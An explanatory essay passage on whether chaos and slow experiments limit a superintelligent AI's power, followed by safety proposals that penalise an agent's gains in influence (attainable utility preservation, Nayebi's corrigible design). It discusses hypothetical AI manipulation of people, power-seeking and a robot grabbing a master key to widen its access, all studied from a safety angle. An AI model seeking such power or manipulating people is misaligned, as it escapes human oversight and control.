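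Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, are closer to roulette. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Pinball forecasts have the same problem within seconds. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs. According to Chalkdust's *Chaotic scattering*, the physicist Pierre Gaspard and the chemist Stuart Rice were the first to analyse this arrangement in detail.

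Suppose each disc has a radius *R*, the gaps between discs are *L* wide, and a forecast of the ball's path is slightly too far to one side. The real ball hits a different point on the disc, where the curved surface faces a slightly different way. In a nearly head-on collision, the surface direction differs by the error divided by *R*. Reflection doubles that difference, and the error then widens as the ball crosses the gap:

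new error ≥ (2*L* ÷ *R*) × old error

With discs of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 0.04 millimetres after 8 bounces, 1 millimetre after 10 and 2.4 centimetres after 12. The last error is larger than a disc's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disc could miss it.

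Better measurement helps little. With an initial error of 0.1 millimetres, the forecast fails after three or four bounces. Reducing the error a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more. For an 80-gram ball rolling at one metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics forbids precision finer than an atom's width is too strong for something as heavy as a pinball. But even an error of 10⁻¹⁷ metres would extend the forecast only to about 22 bounces.

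### Nudging the ball

Many readers accepted the calculation but rejected the conclusion that chaos limits what an intelligent player can achieve. Heninger himself explains that experts get high scores by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the discs. Players who can prevent the bounces this way don't need to know where the ball would be after 12 of them. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

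A player who could touch the ball between the discs wouldn't need to avoid them either. A machine that measures the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres and nudges it after every bounce only has to correct an error of about half a millimetre each time, and could continue for as long as its equipment lasted. At one metre per second, the ball crosses a 5-centimetre gap in a twentieth of a second. A person who takes a fifth of a second to react would miss four bounces, by which time the error would be 6 centimetres. In this game, quick reactions help far more than long forecasts. Another commenter observed that speed, accurate prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another, citing fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple controllers manage a chaotic plasma.

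Control of a chaotic system lasts only while the controller stays in contact with it, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. A much less intelligent controller can also cancel a cleverer machine's nudges by correcting the ball more often. Chaos severely limits prediction from a distance, but a machine with fast sensors and actuators can often work around that limit. Its control again depends largely on what equipment it has and who else is using theirs.

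Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. A reader answered that ordinary people already manipulate one another without predicting every thought. Another commenter compared a superintelligence in the real world to a perfect Go player who loses to an average opponent given enough extra stones at the start. Someone replied that an AI has to beat only people, not physics, and that people who see no danger are giving it advantages.

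### Science at the speed of experiments

A machine that needs new technology to increase its influence may have to wait for experiments. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that nobody could discover how human cells age just by reading everything in print and thinking about it. The existing evidence is incomplete and contradictory, and new experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider.

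Simulations can save time, and Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science. But a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out. To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers have to compare the simulation with the real process, which still takes just as long.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them for thinking and 40 for experiments. If a machine thinks a thousand times faster and everything else stays the same, the project takes just over 40 days, so it finishes only two and a half times as fast. The same machine would finish a purely theoretical project of 100 days in less than two and a half hours. This may help explain why language models that can prove new theorems still needed months of laboratory work to improve a protein recipe.

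Yudkowsky discussed this bottleneck four years before Kelly. Computers can carry out a great many consecutive steps in a short time. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many consecutive steps in a day. But astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait just as long for a telescope.

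Yudkowsky then considers why the wait might be shorter than it seems. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, not instruments, usually limit the speed of research. There has been little reason to build much faster instruments while slow human brains have to use them, but if instruments became the bottleneck, a rational investor would spend more on improving them. A clever system might also need fewer experiments, because people probably extract only a small part of the information in their data.

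His answer is that new instruments take longer to build than new software. He compares the delay to one in Fermi's reactor, which shows how a small, slow component can control the pace of a very fast process. About 0.6 percent of the reactor's neutrons arrived late, and the reaction could not grow without them, so it doubled only every two minutes. With the same growth per generation but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

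Yudkowsky concludes that a fast AI might well spend time waiting for the physical world, but that the wait might not look long to people. He pictures the AI as a civilisation of fast thinkers in a box with a slow internet connection, all trying to find quicker ways to act. He also thought that if thinking alone could predict the shapes of proteins, technology built from molecular machines would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and the molecular machines haven't followed. AlphaFold was not the general superintelligence he had in mind, so this is only modest evidence against him. The case is better evidence for Kelly, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

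Neither writer knows how many experiments a much more intelligent scientist would need. If the hypothetical machine needed nearly as many as people do, its influence would grow about as fast as its laboratories could run experiments, which would give people time to notice and respond. If it needed far fewer, Kelly's examples from human science would be a poor guide.

### Attainable utility preservation

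Some safety researchers try to limit an agent's influence directly, whatever its intelligence. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They worried that if designers gave an agent the wrong goal, correcting it later would be useless if the agent had already broken something the right goal required. Their method therefore penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

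The agent scores each possible action *a* in a state *s* as follows:

score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the agent's real task, and ∅ means doing nothing. The sums cover other goals, numbered *i*. *Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum stops the units of reward from affecting the penalty, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

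Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel. It can walk round a crate, push the crate into a corner and be unable to get it back out, or take a master key and go through a locked storeroom. The two other goals are to move the crate to a window and to fetch things from the storeroom. For simplicity, the table treats each plan as one action and sets λ to 10. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Task reward | *Q* for moving the crate | *Q* for using the storeroom | Penalty | Score |
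|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the crate | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Take the master key | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | −1 |

The penalty makes the robot walk round instead of pushing the crate or taking the key. Taking the key damages nothing, but it would let the robot do much more, and the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The formula therefore measures power in roughly Bales's sense. Empowerment, by comparison, counts the outcomes an agent can bring about and detect, regardless of which goals they would serve.

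Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where it produced cautious and effective behaviour even when they generated the other goals at random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random goal was enough for the agent to finish its task while avoiding many side effects.

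The strictness of the penalty has to suit the task. In the parcel example, the robot chooses the key if λ is below about 1.7 and does nothing if λ is above 50. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. And the method ignores any harm that leaves the agent's chosen set of abilities unchanged.

Delayed harm causes a subtler problem. Suppose an action will make a vase fall in an hour, but the agent could still catch it. The agent's ability to keep the vase whole hasn't changed yet, so there may be no penalty, even though the agent doesn't intend to catch it. Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, pointed out that the formula also covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so it can miss power that passes to another system. That is a serious gap for an AI that acts mainly through people and other machines. Nobody could calculate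 such an AI's *Q* values exactly either, so a learned model would have to estimate them, and it might be wrong.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes attainable utility preservation one part of a larger design. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to an off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. The low-impact objective uses a version of the method based on the agent's beliefs, so it works even when the agent can't observe everything. The task has the lowest priority, and the objectives are weighted so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety objective. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning these objectives create only a limited chance of violating them. He also proves that if attackers can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it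 will ever violate the safety objectives.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) focus on the power of people instead. They propose that an AI should increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, with extra weight on those who have little power. Such an agent would have a reason to leave the master key with the office staff, whereas the parcel robot leaves the key alone only to avoid losing points.
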